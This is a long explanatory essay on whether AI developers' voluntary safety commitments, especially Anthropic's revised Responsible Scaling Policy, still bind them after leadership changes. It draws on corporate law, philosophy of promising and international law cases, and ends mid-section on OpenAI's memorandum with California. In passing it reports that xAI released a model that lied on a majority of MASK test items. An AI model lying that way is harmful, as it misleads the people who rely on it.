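# Whether public AI safety commitments bind a developer after its leadership changes

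## What a public safety commitment is and who can change it

An AI safety commitment is a public statement in which a company that develops AI models says what it will or will not do to limit the harm those models could cause. The best-known examples date from 2023 or later. No law required the early ones, and usually only the company signed them. The people who write a commitment sometimes leave the company before carrying it out.

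Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main job, and he led its rewriting. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. On the same day, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he did not think "unilateral commitments were ever a good idea". He had not been at Anthropic when it made them, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). This raises the question of whether the 2023 commitments still bind the company when the person who led their rewriting thinks they were a mistake.

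In 2023 Karnofsky had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of such policies, so he was partly rejecting his own work. He maintains that Anthropic always kept the right to revise the policy, but concedes that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

### Company policies, joint pledges and signed agreements

A *unilateral commitment* is a public statement by one developer about its own conduct, which no other party signs. The most detailed ones are *safety frameworks*, in which developers explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without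 adequate safeguards. Nine months later, Anthropic's announcement of the rewrite, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called it a "voluntary framework". The two descriptions are compatible, because Anthropic wrote the policy voluntarily and chose to call it a commitment.

Developers have built much of this material from *if-then commitments*. Karnofsky explained the term for a general readership in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. In his worked example, the "if" is a model that can coach a malicious amateur through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise, and the model gives them a better than 10 percent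 chance of success. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store its weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can do neither should not deploy the model or even keep it. If-then commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about how soon the danger will come can agree to the same commitment. If the capability never arrives, the developer has done little more than some testing.

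At the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies made a joint pledge to governments. The UK government announced these Frontier AI Safety Commitments with the Republic of Korea on 21 May 2024, in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,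 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The strongest commitment is in the fourth of its eight numbered paragraphs, where the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the thresholds.

The "not develop or deploy" commitment is strong, but it leaves the companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether it has crossed them. The companies also gave notice that their approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve", in which case they will publish the change and their reasons. It is debatable whether this would allow a company to delete the "not develop or deploy" line, since changing one's approach to an outcome is different from giving up the outcome. The two governments that announced the pledge accepted no duties under it and gained no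 power to demand performance or veto a change, although it sounds like a treaty because the companies call themselves "the undersigned organisations" and the British government spoke of "signatories".

In a *signed bilateral agreement*, two parties each accept terms. For example, a developer might contract to give a testing laboratory access to every new model thirty days before release. The laboratory is then a *counterparty*, which can complain if the developer doesn't provide access and refuse if the developer asks to give access only ten days before release. OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general of California is a real example. Whether a court would enforce a particular agreement depends on its terms.

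### The parts of a commitment

A document that the board approves and the company publishes is a statement by the company. An employee's informal assurance is harder to classify, and part of the dispute about Anthropic concerns such assurances. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. Mowshowitz quotes Habryka's remarks at length.

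A promise to the public at large has no single recipient who can hold the company to it or release the company from it. Outsiders can instead point to *reliance*, which means acting on a promise in a way that leaves them worse off if the company breaks it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one critic claimed that many people had made career decisions based on the pause commitment. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom.

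Commitments also differ in how definite their wording is. Brittney Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, collects several cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026). In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a coding model, but the framework was definite enough to leave no doubt about what the threshold was.

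In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour by any model with that rating. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher observes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

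Looser wording can make a commitment almost impossible to breach. In the Biden White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of July 2023, seven companies promised, among other things, to commission attacks on their own models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming") and to "prioritize research on societal risks". Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023) that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore run the tests, get alarming results and release the model anyway without breaking its commitment.

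A *revision clause* sets out who may change a commitment and how. Changes to the first RSP needed the approval of Anthropic's board after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The board could therefore make a change even if the trustees objected. Anthropic calls the policy "a living document" and has revised it often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, is the ninth version in under three years, though the company describes several of the changes as minor. The White House list has no revision clause, but the companies said they intended its commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground.

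An *escape clause* is a condition, stated in advance, under which the developer may stop complying. The condition is usually a rival's conduct. In Karnofsky's sample wording for the Carnegie Endowment, the only trigger is that an actor not keeping to similar commitments is close to building more capable models. METR's earlier proposal, which Karnofsky reprints, sets much stricter conditions. The developer must believe that the risk from others' scaling is unacceptably high, and it must have exhausted the alternatives, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It must also tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe. Version 2 of the RSP was between the two in strictness. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own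 safeguards, reasoning that its extra contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

These two clauses work badly together. METR's version of the escape clause requires a developer to be candid about departing from its commitment, but a developer that can freely revise the commitment can avoid that requirement by rewriting the text. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 instead of invoking an exception. Karnofsky defends this by arguing that openly revising the policy sends a better message to other developers than invoking an escape clause at the last moment and finding that nobody is alarmed.

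One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that a company has not committed to pausing under condition X if it can change the commitment at any time. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the RSP's clarity in 2023, replied that he had only claimed the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that they would never move. This distinction is sound, but it also supports most of the critics' argument, because anyone deciding whether to rely on a line needs to know who can move it and how easily.

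### Four changes in leadership

"New leadership" covers several different events, and how much each one matters depends largely on the revision clause.

A new chief executive controls the budget, the release schedule and the effort that staff put into the safeguards, but can only propose changes to the policy where the board alone can amend it. A new board can make those changes itself, including repealing commitments its directors never voted for, without breaking any rule in the document. A new owner will typically act through the board, by replacing directors, but may also make the developer part of a larger group with its own policies, after which no one may be responsible for the old commitment.

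The fourth event is a new person taking charge of the policy while the chief executive stays. Anthropic's case only partly fits, because Karnofsky led the redrafting but describes his role as that of an adviser who reported to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. The change of personnel is also a limited excuse. Karnofsky can fairly say that he did not make Anthropic's promise, but Dario Amodei cannot, because he ran the company both when it adopted the pause commitment and when it withdrew it. Habryka makes a similar point about the senior employees who had vouched for the RSP. In his view, they had drafted the policy and were almost certainly involved in the decision to change it.

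Governments also change, so the officials who obtained a promise may leave before the executives who gave it. The British announcement of the Seoul pledge now carries a notice that it was published under the Sunak government, which lost office two months later, and the White House list is kept in an archive of the Biden administration's web pages.

### Legal, moral and practical force

A commitment's *binding force* is whatever holds the developer to it. This force is legal if a court or regulator can act on a breach, moral if the developer owes it to someone to keep the commitment, and practical if a breach would harm the developer. The three kinds often occur together, but they don't have to.

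Suppose a small developer called Larch announces that it will not release any model until an outside laboratory has tested it for dangerous biological knowledge. A biologist turns down a better-paid job and joins Larch because of that announcement. A year later, a new chief executive drops the tests. No law covers the announcement, it is not in her contract, and neither customers nor journalists notice the change. Most people would say that Larch has wronged her, but Larch faces no consequences, because the promise had only moral force.

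In a different version of the case, Larch told everyone from the start that the testing was a trial it might end at any time, and nobody acted on the announcement. But its largest customer, a hospital group, has come to like the tests and would leave without them. The new chief executive continues them only to keep that customer.

Or suppose the state passes a law requiring developers to follow the safety policies they publish, but gives the regulator no staff. Suppose also that the tests in Larch's policy are now obsolete and protect nobody. Larch breaks the law each time it skips a test, but it pays no fine and, leaving aside any general duty to obey the law, lets nobody down.

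A company's legal and voluntary promises can also end up in separate documents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a second, thinner document to satisfy it, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The state therefore could not enforce the promises in the company's better-known voluntary policy. Gallagher considers the binding document "vague and discretionary" next to the detailed voluntary one, and reads the arrangement as an exercise in minimising commitments. A more charitable reading is that a company that expects to keep rewriting an experimental policy has good reason not to make each draft a legal duty.

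People who argue about the RSP often have different kinds of force in mind. Karnofsky writes mostly about practical force. He says the original design never needed ironclad commitments, only a company that would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had publicly tied to safety. Mowshowitz makes a moral claim, that Anthropic must answer for breaking its promises even if it was right to break them. He quotes Habryka in support, who thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, but that people should still hold the company accountable.

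## Whether a company's promise binds its later leaders

Habryka can hold Anthropic accountable for abandoning its old policy only if the company is still responsible in 2026 for what it said in 2023, and only if publishing the policy amounted to making a promise. A sceptic can deny the first because a company's leaders change, and the second because nobody outside Anthropic signed or accepted the policy.

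### Who made the promise

In law, the promisor is the company. A corporation is a legal person that owns property, borrows money and makes contracts in its own name, and it continues to exist when its directors, officers and shareholders change. A chief executive who signs a ten-year lease for the company signs as its agent. If she resigns after a year, the company still owes the rent. She is not personally liable for it, and her successor cannot refuse to have the company pay because someone else signed the lease.

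It is less obvious that a moral obligation can work this way. Courts can attach debts to a legal fiction, but one might think that only people can really promise, because only people understand what they are promising. "Anthropic promised" would then mean that certain directors and employees promised, and the promise would bind them but not their successors.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue against this view in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as anything that has beliefs and goals and acts on its goals in light of its beliefs. They think that some organisations qualify, and that an organisation's beliefs are more than a tally of its members' beliefs. Their main evidence is a puzzle about voting called the discursive dilemma.

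Suppose a developer's policy is to delay a release if the model has a dangerous capability and the safeguards against it are inadequate. Three directors consider the case:

| | Does the model have the capability? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should the company delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

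Each director's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that the policy draws from them. A company that decided every question by majority vote would eventually contradict itself in this way, and outsiders could not deal with it as a single party. It needs a procedure for staying consistent, such as voting on the two conditions and letting the policy settle the rest. Under that procedure, the company delays the release even though two of its three directors think it should not. So the company's judgment on a question can differ from that of most of its directors.

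The same problem arises over time. If a company's directors in 2026 vote without regard to its past decisions, they will soon contradict what it decided in 2023. Lenders and employees need to know that the company will treat its earlier decisions as its own, even when it reconsiders them.

List and Pettit also argue that to be held responsible, an agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which of them happens. A developer with a board, a safety team and the power to withhold a model seems to meet all three conditions. Some philosophers doubt that a company understands anything beyond what its staff understand, but they also have to explain why a company still owes rent after its chief executive changes. The natural explanation is that people who take over an organisation take over its commitments along with its assets. That explanation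 also covers promises, whether or not a company has a mind of its own.

### What a board cannot do to its successors

A promise can outlast the leaders who made it, but their successors may still be able to change it. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, limits how far one board can restrict the next. The state's Supreme Court explained this limit in a 1998 takeover case, *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro* (available on FindLaw).

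Quickturn made equipment for checking the designs of complex computer chips. In August 1998 Mentor Graphics offered to buy it for $12.125 a share, about 50 percent above the market price, and announced that it would try to replace the directors. Quickturn already had a "poison pill", a plan that lets every shareholder except a hostile bidder buy stock cheaply once the bidder's holding passes a set level. A pill makes a takeover prohibitively expensive unless the directors first cancel it. Quickturn's directors thought the offer was too low and feared that a board elected with Mentor's support would cancel the pill and sell the company. So they amended the plan to prevent a newly elected board from canceling the pill for six months if doing so would help whoever had backed its election.

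A lower court struck the amendment down as an excessive response to the bid. The Supreme Court also struck it down, but on a more basic ground. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, the board manages the company, and any limit on its authority must be in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding charter. Quickturn's certificate contained no such limit. The amendment restricted the new directors in only one respect and for only six months, but the restriction covered a matter as important as the sale of the company. The judges added that a contract is unenforceable to the extent that it limits directors in carrying out their fiduciary duties to act carefully and loyally for the company and its shareholders.

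If an AI developer's board had resolved in 2023 that no later board could weaken its safety policy before 2030, the resolution would probably have been invalid for the same reason, although *Quickturn* was about a takeover and no court has applied it to a safety policy. A revision clause therefore weakens a published policy less than it seems to, because the next board can revise the policy even without one. A developer that wants a more lasting restriction can put it in its certificate, which the board cannot amend without a shareholder vote. In 2024 the Delaware legislature also gave companies more freedom to limit themselves by contracts with their shareholders, but a policy addressed to the public is not such a contract.

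A board can sign a ten-year lease even though it cannot take away its successors' power to manage the company. Signing a lease uses that power without reducing it. The next board can pay the rent, renegotiate, sublet the building, or leave and pay damages. Quickturn's amendment, by contrast, took a decision away from the new directors altogether. The Delaware Supreme Court had drawn a similar line two years earlier in *Grimes v. Donald*, a dispute about a chief executive's employment contract. The court remarked that a board that has decided to make bricks has less freedom to make bottles, but has not abdicated by making that choice.

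How firmly a contract binds a company also depends on what kind of right the other party has. *Irredeemable*, by the law firm Farrell Fritz, describes a Delaware case about preferred stockholders, whose shares carry special rights, in this case a right to make the company buy the shares back. The court contrasted them with lenders, who are due fixed payments by a fixed date and have remedies if the company defaults. Statute and common law limited the stockholders' right, so they could not force the company to buy "no matter what". Someone who has only read a company's safety policy has neither a lender's right to payment nor a stockholder's right to a buyback.

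*Quickturn* supports the claim that a later board has the power to change a safety policy, but not that the change wrongs nobody. A board also has the power to default on a loan, and the default can still wrong the lender. Fiduciary duty doesn't settle the moral question either, because it doesn't require directors to drop every commitment that costs the shareholders money. Delaware courts give directors wide discretion over what serves the company in the long run, and keeping its word often does. Anthropic's directors have even more discretion because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

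### Promises, vows and statements of intention

If a company in 2026 is still responsible for what it said in 2023, its obligations depend on what kind of statement it made. "We will not release a model that we cannot make safe" could be a statement of intention, a vow or a promise. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius distinguished three similar ways of speaking about one's future conduct in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625).

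Someone who states an intention reports what she now plans to do. She must be sincere, but she may change her mind. If I tell a colleague I'm going to the conference in June and then stay at home, I haven't broken a promise, though I should perhaps tell him my plans have changed if I know he is booking a room next to mine.

A vow goes further, because the speaker treats the matter as settled. A man who swears off alcohol considers himself bound, and he fails by his own standard if he drinks. But the barman has no grounds for complaint and cannot release him from the vow.

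A promise gives somebody else a right. If I promise my colleague to give his talk in June, he can complain if I don't, and he can also release me from the promise. Grotius thought this right passes to the other person only when he accepts it.

Judith Jarvis Thomson gave a modern version of the acceptance view in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). On her account, you give someone your word by inviting them to rely on what you say, and you have not given it until they receive and accept the invitation. This view is appealing partly because nobody should be able to force a right on another person. If I announce that I will visit you every Sunday, and you never wanted the visits, I don't seem to owe them to you.

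On the acceptance view, a published safety policy is an open invitation. Most of the public has never heard of it, so the company has promised them nothing. Acceptance doesn't require a signature, though. Larch's biologist accepted by taking the job. The same text could therefore be a promise to her and only a vow as far as her neighbour is concerned. This result is untidy but may be accurate. It also makes it more important to know who relied on what, and Karnofsky says he has seen few facts about this in Anthropic's case.

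In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that breaking a promise is wrong because of the expectation that the speaker set out to create. Suppose Ana deliberately leads Ben to expect that she will do something unless he agrees otherwise. She knows that he wants to be assured of it, she means to assure him, and each knows that the other understands this. Ana must then do it unless Ben consents or she has a special justification, even if Ben never accepted the promise and lost nothing by trusting her.

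Scanlon also describes a weaker duty. A speaker who has led people to expect something, even through carelessness, must take reasonable steps to prevent them from suffering serious losses as a result. She can often do this by warning them in time or by compensating them. American courts protect some people in this position under the doctrine of promissory estoppel. A developer that owes only this weaker duty can drop a safety commitment if it gives enough notice, but notice is not enough if the developer has made a promise in Scanlon's full sense.

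Some safety policies arguably meet the conditions of the full duty. Developers publish them partly to reassure people who want reassurance, including officials and possible recruits, and Anthropic called its policy "a public commitment". The words "unless he agrees otherwise" are harder to apply, because Ben can release Ana from her promise, but the public cannot meet and release a company. If nobody can release the company, its promise to the world would be stricter than a promise to a friend, which seems wrong.

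The most plausible solution is to treat the revision clause as a substitute for consent, because the company tells readers in advance what will count as a proper change. On this view, a reader of Anthropic's first policy could expect the pause commitment to hold until the board changed it by the stated procedure. Such a commitment is much weaker than a promise to pause whatever happens. The informal assurances Habryka says he received from employees were stronger, because they left the company no way to back out. If those employees had the authority to speak for Anthropic, their assurances came closer to a promise in Scanlon's sense than the policy did.

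Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argued in 2003 that Scanlon's account is circular. Ben can be confident that Ana will act only if he thinks she has a reason to. That reason is supposed to be her obligation, but the obligation exists only once Ben is confident. The circularity disappears if Ana has another reason to act. A company usually has one, because breaking a public commitment is embarrassing. Karnofsky's idea that embarrassment would keep Anthropic to its standards therefore fits well with a moral obligation, since the prospect of embarrassment gives readers a reason for confidence before the obligation exists.

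Another problem is that, on a strict reading of Scanlon, a developer does not owe the full duty to critics who always expected it to back out, because its promise gave them no assurance. But a man with a long record of unpaid debts still owes the money he promised to repay, even if the lender expected to lose it. The acceptance view handles this case better, because a lender can accept a promise that he doubts.

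### How international law treats the promises of states

International law has addressed whether a state's promise still binds it after the leader who made it is replaced, and whether a promise binds a state if no one accepted it. The cases are a useful comparison because states change leaders often, sometimes violently, and judges have had to decide which leaders' statements bind the state. International law does not govern companies, however. Nobody can sue Anthropic before the International Court of Justice, and an American court would have no reason to apply these cases to a company's policy.

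In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, overthrew the president. He held an election, won it by about 61,000 votes to 259, and governed under a new constitution until 1919, when he resigned and left for Europe. The next government restored the old constitution and passed a Law of Nullities, which cancelled all contracts between Tinoco's executive and private parties. Britain objected on behalf of a bank and an oil company, and the two governments asked William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States, to arbitrate. The United Nations later published his award as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923).

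Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's government had been unconstitutional, and that Britain, which had never recognised it, could not rely on its acts. Taft rejected both arguments. Tinoco had in fact governed the country for two years, peacefully and with public acquiescence. A state remains the same state when its government changes, so it is still bound by what earlier governments undertook, including those that seized power. Costa Rica could not use its restored constitution as a defence either, because for this purpose it was like a new law passed after the event.

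The two companies nevertheless gained little. Taft asked whether each claim would have been valid against Tinoco's own government. Shortly before the regime fell, the bank had paid out $200,000, half to Tinoco for a "trip abroad" and half to his brother, supposedly as four years' salary and expenses for running a legation in Italy. Taft found that the bank knew the money was for the brothers' personal use, and the bank recovered only a mortgage that Costa Rica had since obtained on the brother's estates. The oil company's claim failed because its concession limited its future taxes. Tinoco's own constitution required the full Congress to vote on such a limit, and only one chamber had approved the concession.

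On Taft's approach, an obligation survives a change of leadership, but the new leaders can use any defence that the old ones could have used, including that whoever made the promise had no authority to make it. If company promises worked the same way, a policy approved by the board would survive a change of chief executive. An employee's private assurance would be open to the same objection as the oil concession, that the person who gave it lacked the authority to do so, whoever was running the company.

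Costa Rica's contracts had counterparties, but half a century later the International Court of Justice (1974) had to decide in the *Nuclear Tests* case whether a state could bind itself without one. Australia had asked the court to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France refused to appear, but during 1974 its president and ministers said on several occasions, including at a press conference and in a speech to the United Nations, that the tests would move underground and the current atmospheric series would be the last.

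The judges held, by nine votes to six, that these statements had bound France and so left nothing to decide in Australia's claim. A public declaration creates a legal obligation if the state making it intends to be bound. No other state has to accept it, reply to it or give anything in return. The declaration can be oral or written, and the president's words counted as acts of the French state. The judges based the rule on good faith, which also underlies the duty to keep treaties. They said France had to assume other states might rely on what it announced.

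Australia did not think it had received a promise. Its attorney-general had told the Senate in September that the French foreign minister's statement fell "far short" of an undertaking and left France free to resume testing. The court said it had to interpret the statements for itself. This is about as far as a legal rule can be from the acceptance view, since the state that benefited from the promise had denied that there was one.

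The court also held that the French undertaking could not be read as relying on "an arbitrary power of reconsideration", so France could not later claim that it had kept a right to change its mind whenever it liked. Later rules on such declarations allow states to withdraw them in some circumstances.

It is debatable how far the case can be relied on. The judges said that they would read statements limiting a state's freedom restrictively, yet they found a firm obligation in a set of remarks that included a hedged one. The French embassy in New Zealand had said that the tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". The court set the hedge aside because the president and the defence minister had later spoken without it. The court also had a practical reason to find a promise, because doing so ended the case. According to the commentary *Word Made Law*, the court chose not to confront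 whether the tests were illegal, and France might well have ignored an adverse ruling.

The wording of France's promise mattered again two presidents later. In June 1995 France announced a last series of eight underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and New Zealand, which had brought a parallel case in 1973, asked the court to reopen it. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Order of 22 September 1995* (1995) records that the judges dismissed the request because it did not fall within the terms of the earlier judgment, which concerned atmospheric tests. France had promised only to stop testing in the atmosphere, so its promise did not cover underground tests.

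In *Frontier Dispute Case (Burkina Faso / Mali)*, a chamber of the International Court of Justice declined in 1986 to treat a president's statement as a promise. Burkina Faso (then Upper Volta) and Mali had fought over their border in December 1974, and a mediation commission of the Organization of African Unity was looking for a solution. In April 1975 Mali's president told a news agency that if the commission decided that the border ran through Bamako, Mali's capital, "my Government will comply with the decision". Burkina Faso later argued that Mali had thereby accepted the commission's solution as binding.

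The chamber held that the interview did not bind Mali. The test was whether Mali had intended to take on a legal obligation, and the circumstances suggested that it had not. In 1974, France could not easily have bound itself except by public declaration, because a negotiated settlement with Australia would have undermined its position that the tests were lawful. Mali and its neighbour, however, could have signed an agreement to accept the commission's findings. Since they had not, the chamber would not treat a remark to a journalist as a substitute. The two states did sign an agreement in September 1983 that sent the dispute to the court. After the judgment, Mali's president wrote in a message published by the International Court of Justice (1987) that his country had expressly accepted in advance that the result would be final and binding.

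### Which state a developer resembles

A developer's safety framework resembles the French statements in that the company addresses it to the world at large, repeats it in official documents and expects others to take note. A board-approved policy is also far more deliberate than a remark about Bamako in an interview.

In other respects the developer is more like Mali, because it could have made a formal agreement. Even in 2023, when no American agency could demand a pause, a developer could have given an outside organisation contractual rights or written a restriction into its certificate of incorporation. On the chamber's reasoning, a party that could easily have bound itself formally and didn't probably meant to remain free to change course. The inference is weaker for companies, since a developer might publish a policy instead of signing a contract only because it does not yet know what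 safeguards will work. But that explanation also suggests that the company did not intend to fix the details permanently.

The largest difference from the French case is the revision clause. France never said that its announcement was subject to change, so the court could refuse to imply an arbitrary power to reconsider it. Anthropic's policy said that it might change, so nobody can complain that a right to revise it came as a surprise. Critics can still insist that Anthropic follow the stated procedure, and they can argue, as with the Seoul pledge, that revising a policy is not the same as abandoning it.

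The international cases count against the view that an obligation makes no sense unless someone has accepted the declaration behind it. France incurred such an obligation, and lawyers have had little trouble saying what it was, to whom France owed it and what would have breached it. But the cases do not prove that an unaccepted declaration creates a moral obligation. Courts can adopt a rule because it is useful, and states have a special need to trust one another's announcements because they have no common government.

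### "I was not there when this was promised"

A new leader who wants to drop a commitment often points out that somebody else made it. Larch's second chief executive could truthfully say this about the outside tests, and it does answer some criticisms of him. If the original announcement was rash or insincere, that is his predecessor's fault. He is also not a hypocrite, because he never told anyone the tests were a good idea.

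It doesn't clear him of the decision to stop testing, which was his own. List and Pettit say that holding a company responsible does not excuse the people who act for it. If Larch wrongs the biologist by dropping the tests, it does so through him, and she can reasonably blame him for it. She can also blame him for how he did it, for instance if he let her find out from a colleague.

His absence does not release the company either. The biologist can release Larch from its promise to her, and perhaps a change in circumstances can too, but the arrival of a new chief executive does not. Costa Rica's restored government had a much better excuse than any new chief executive will have. Its members were absent when Tinoco made his contracts, and they also regarded his whole government as a crime. An official committee had called for his indictment. Taft still would not let them cancel the contracts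 on that ground.

A new leader's absence when a promise was made does not affect whether his reason for dropping it is good. If a new chief executive says that the company's safety tests no longer detect anything dangerous, that is a good reason, and it would be equally good if his predecessor had stayed and given it. If he says only that he would never have agreed to the tests, the closest his predecessor could come is to say that she now regrets agreeing, and nobody would think that regret alone released the company. Likewise, if Karnofsky's arguments against unilateral pauses are sound, they are just as sound coming from Dario Amodei, who was at Anthropic when it made its commitments.

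It is generally fair to expect newcomers to carry out promises they consider foolish, because they chose the job when the commitments were already public. They also receive the benefits. Larch's announcement helped it hire the biologist and perhaps win customers, and the new chief executive doesn't propose to give any of that back. Junior staff have more reason to call this unfair, since they have no say in the policy. A new engineer at Larch bears little responsibility for whether the company keeps its word, though she may share in it if she helps hide a breach.

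The excuse is most plausible after a change of ownership, though this depends on the form of the sale. A buyer of Larch's shares gets the company itself, with its debts and contracts, so the company that made the promise is still the same. A buyer of only Larch's models and equipment does not normally take on Larch's obligations unless it agrees to. Larch would still exist and still be committed to testing its models before release, but it would no longer have any models. The buyer could truthfully say that it had promised nothing, but that answer would be less convincing if it had also hired Larch's staff, kept the name and advertised the models to hospitals using Larch's reputation for testing.

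## What a signed agreement adds

If Larch had signed a contract with its outside laboratory, its second chief executive could not have ended the tests by announcing a new policy. Suppose the contract runs for three years and requires Larch to give the laboratory each new model thirty days before release, and not to release the model until the laboratory has reported. Larch pays the laboratory a fee, and the laboratory reserves staff for the work and keeps Larch's secrets.

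### What the laboratory could do

American courts will generally enforce a promise as a contract only if the person who made it asked for something in return and got it. Lawyers call what is given in return *consideration*, and it need not be money. In *Hamer v. Sidway* (1891), an uncle had promised his nephew $5,000 if he gave up drinking, smoking, swearing and gambling until he was 21. The nephew did so, but the uncle died before paying, and his executor refused to pay. New York's highest court made the estate pay, even though the executor had promised nothing himself, because the nephew had given up things he was free to do, and had done so at his uncle's request.

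A published safety policy usually lacks consideration, which is something given in return for a promise, because the developer asks nothing of its readers. The laboratory did give something in return for Larch's promise, so it can sue if Larch skips a test. Larch's biologist can't sue under the contract unless she shows that Larch and the laboratory meant to give her rights of her own. Courts treat most outsiders who would benefit from a contract as "incidental" beneficiaries with no claim.

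Larch also loses the power to revise the terms alone, since the laboratory can refuse a change or ask for something in return. If the agreement let Larch drop any duty whenever it liked, it might not be a contract, because courts call such a promise *illusory* and do not count it as consideration. Anthropic's revision clause, which requires a board vote and consultation with the trustees, is stricter than that, but a laboratory offered a contract on those terms would probably question what it would gain.

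The remedies are weaker than one might expect, because a court usually awards only damages, the sum that would put the laboratory where it would have been if Larch had kept its word. This is roughly the lost fee, minus whatever the laboratory saved by not doing the work. The court does not count the danger to the public. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that a legal duty to keep a contract amounts to a prediction that you will pay damages if you don't. On that view, Larch can skip a safety test if it pays the laboratory these damages.

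The laboratory could instead ask a judge to stop the release, but judges grant such orders only when money would be an inadequate remedy, and the laboratory would have to act within days. The contract could also set in advance a large sum to be paid for a breach. Courts enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss rather than a punishment.

The three-year term stops either side from leaving early, whereas courts often let a party end an open-ended contract on reasonable notice. If Larch merges with another company, the merged company takes over the contract automatically. If Larch sold only the models, the testing duties would not pass to the buyer, so a careful laboratory would insist on a clause that forbids a sale to any buyer who doesn't accept those duties.

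All of this depends on the laboratory wanting to enforce its rights. A laboratory that earns most of its income from Larch may agree to every change Larch proposes, and the public will have no say. The counterparty to OpenAI's best-known safety agreement is much more independent.

### OpenAI's memorandum with California

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It had pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to making AI that benefits humanity, CalMatters reported. In December 2024 it proposed to separate the two. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that criticised the restructuring, the subsidiary would become an ordinary public benefit corporation and the nonprofit would focus on philanthropy, with no explicit role in AI safety. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware to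 allow the plan.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to OpenAI's recapitalization only after the company made concessions. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta credited "extensive negotiations" for concessions on safety and charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a parallel Statement of No Objection, announced on 28 October 2025 in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC.

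OpenAI and California had signed their terms the day before, in a six-page document that the state published as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI described and promised a structure, and in exchange the attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring.

Its main safety terms concern who decides and on what grounds:

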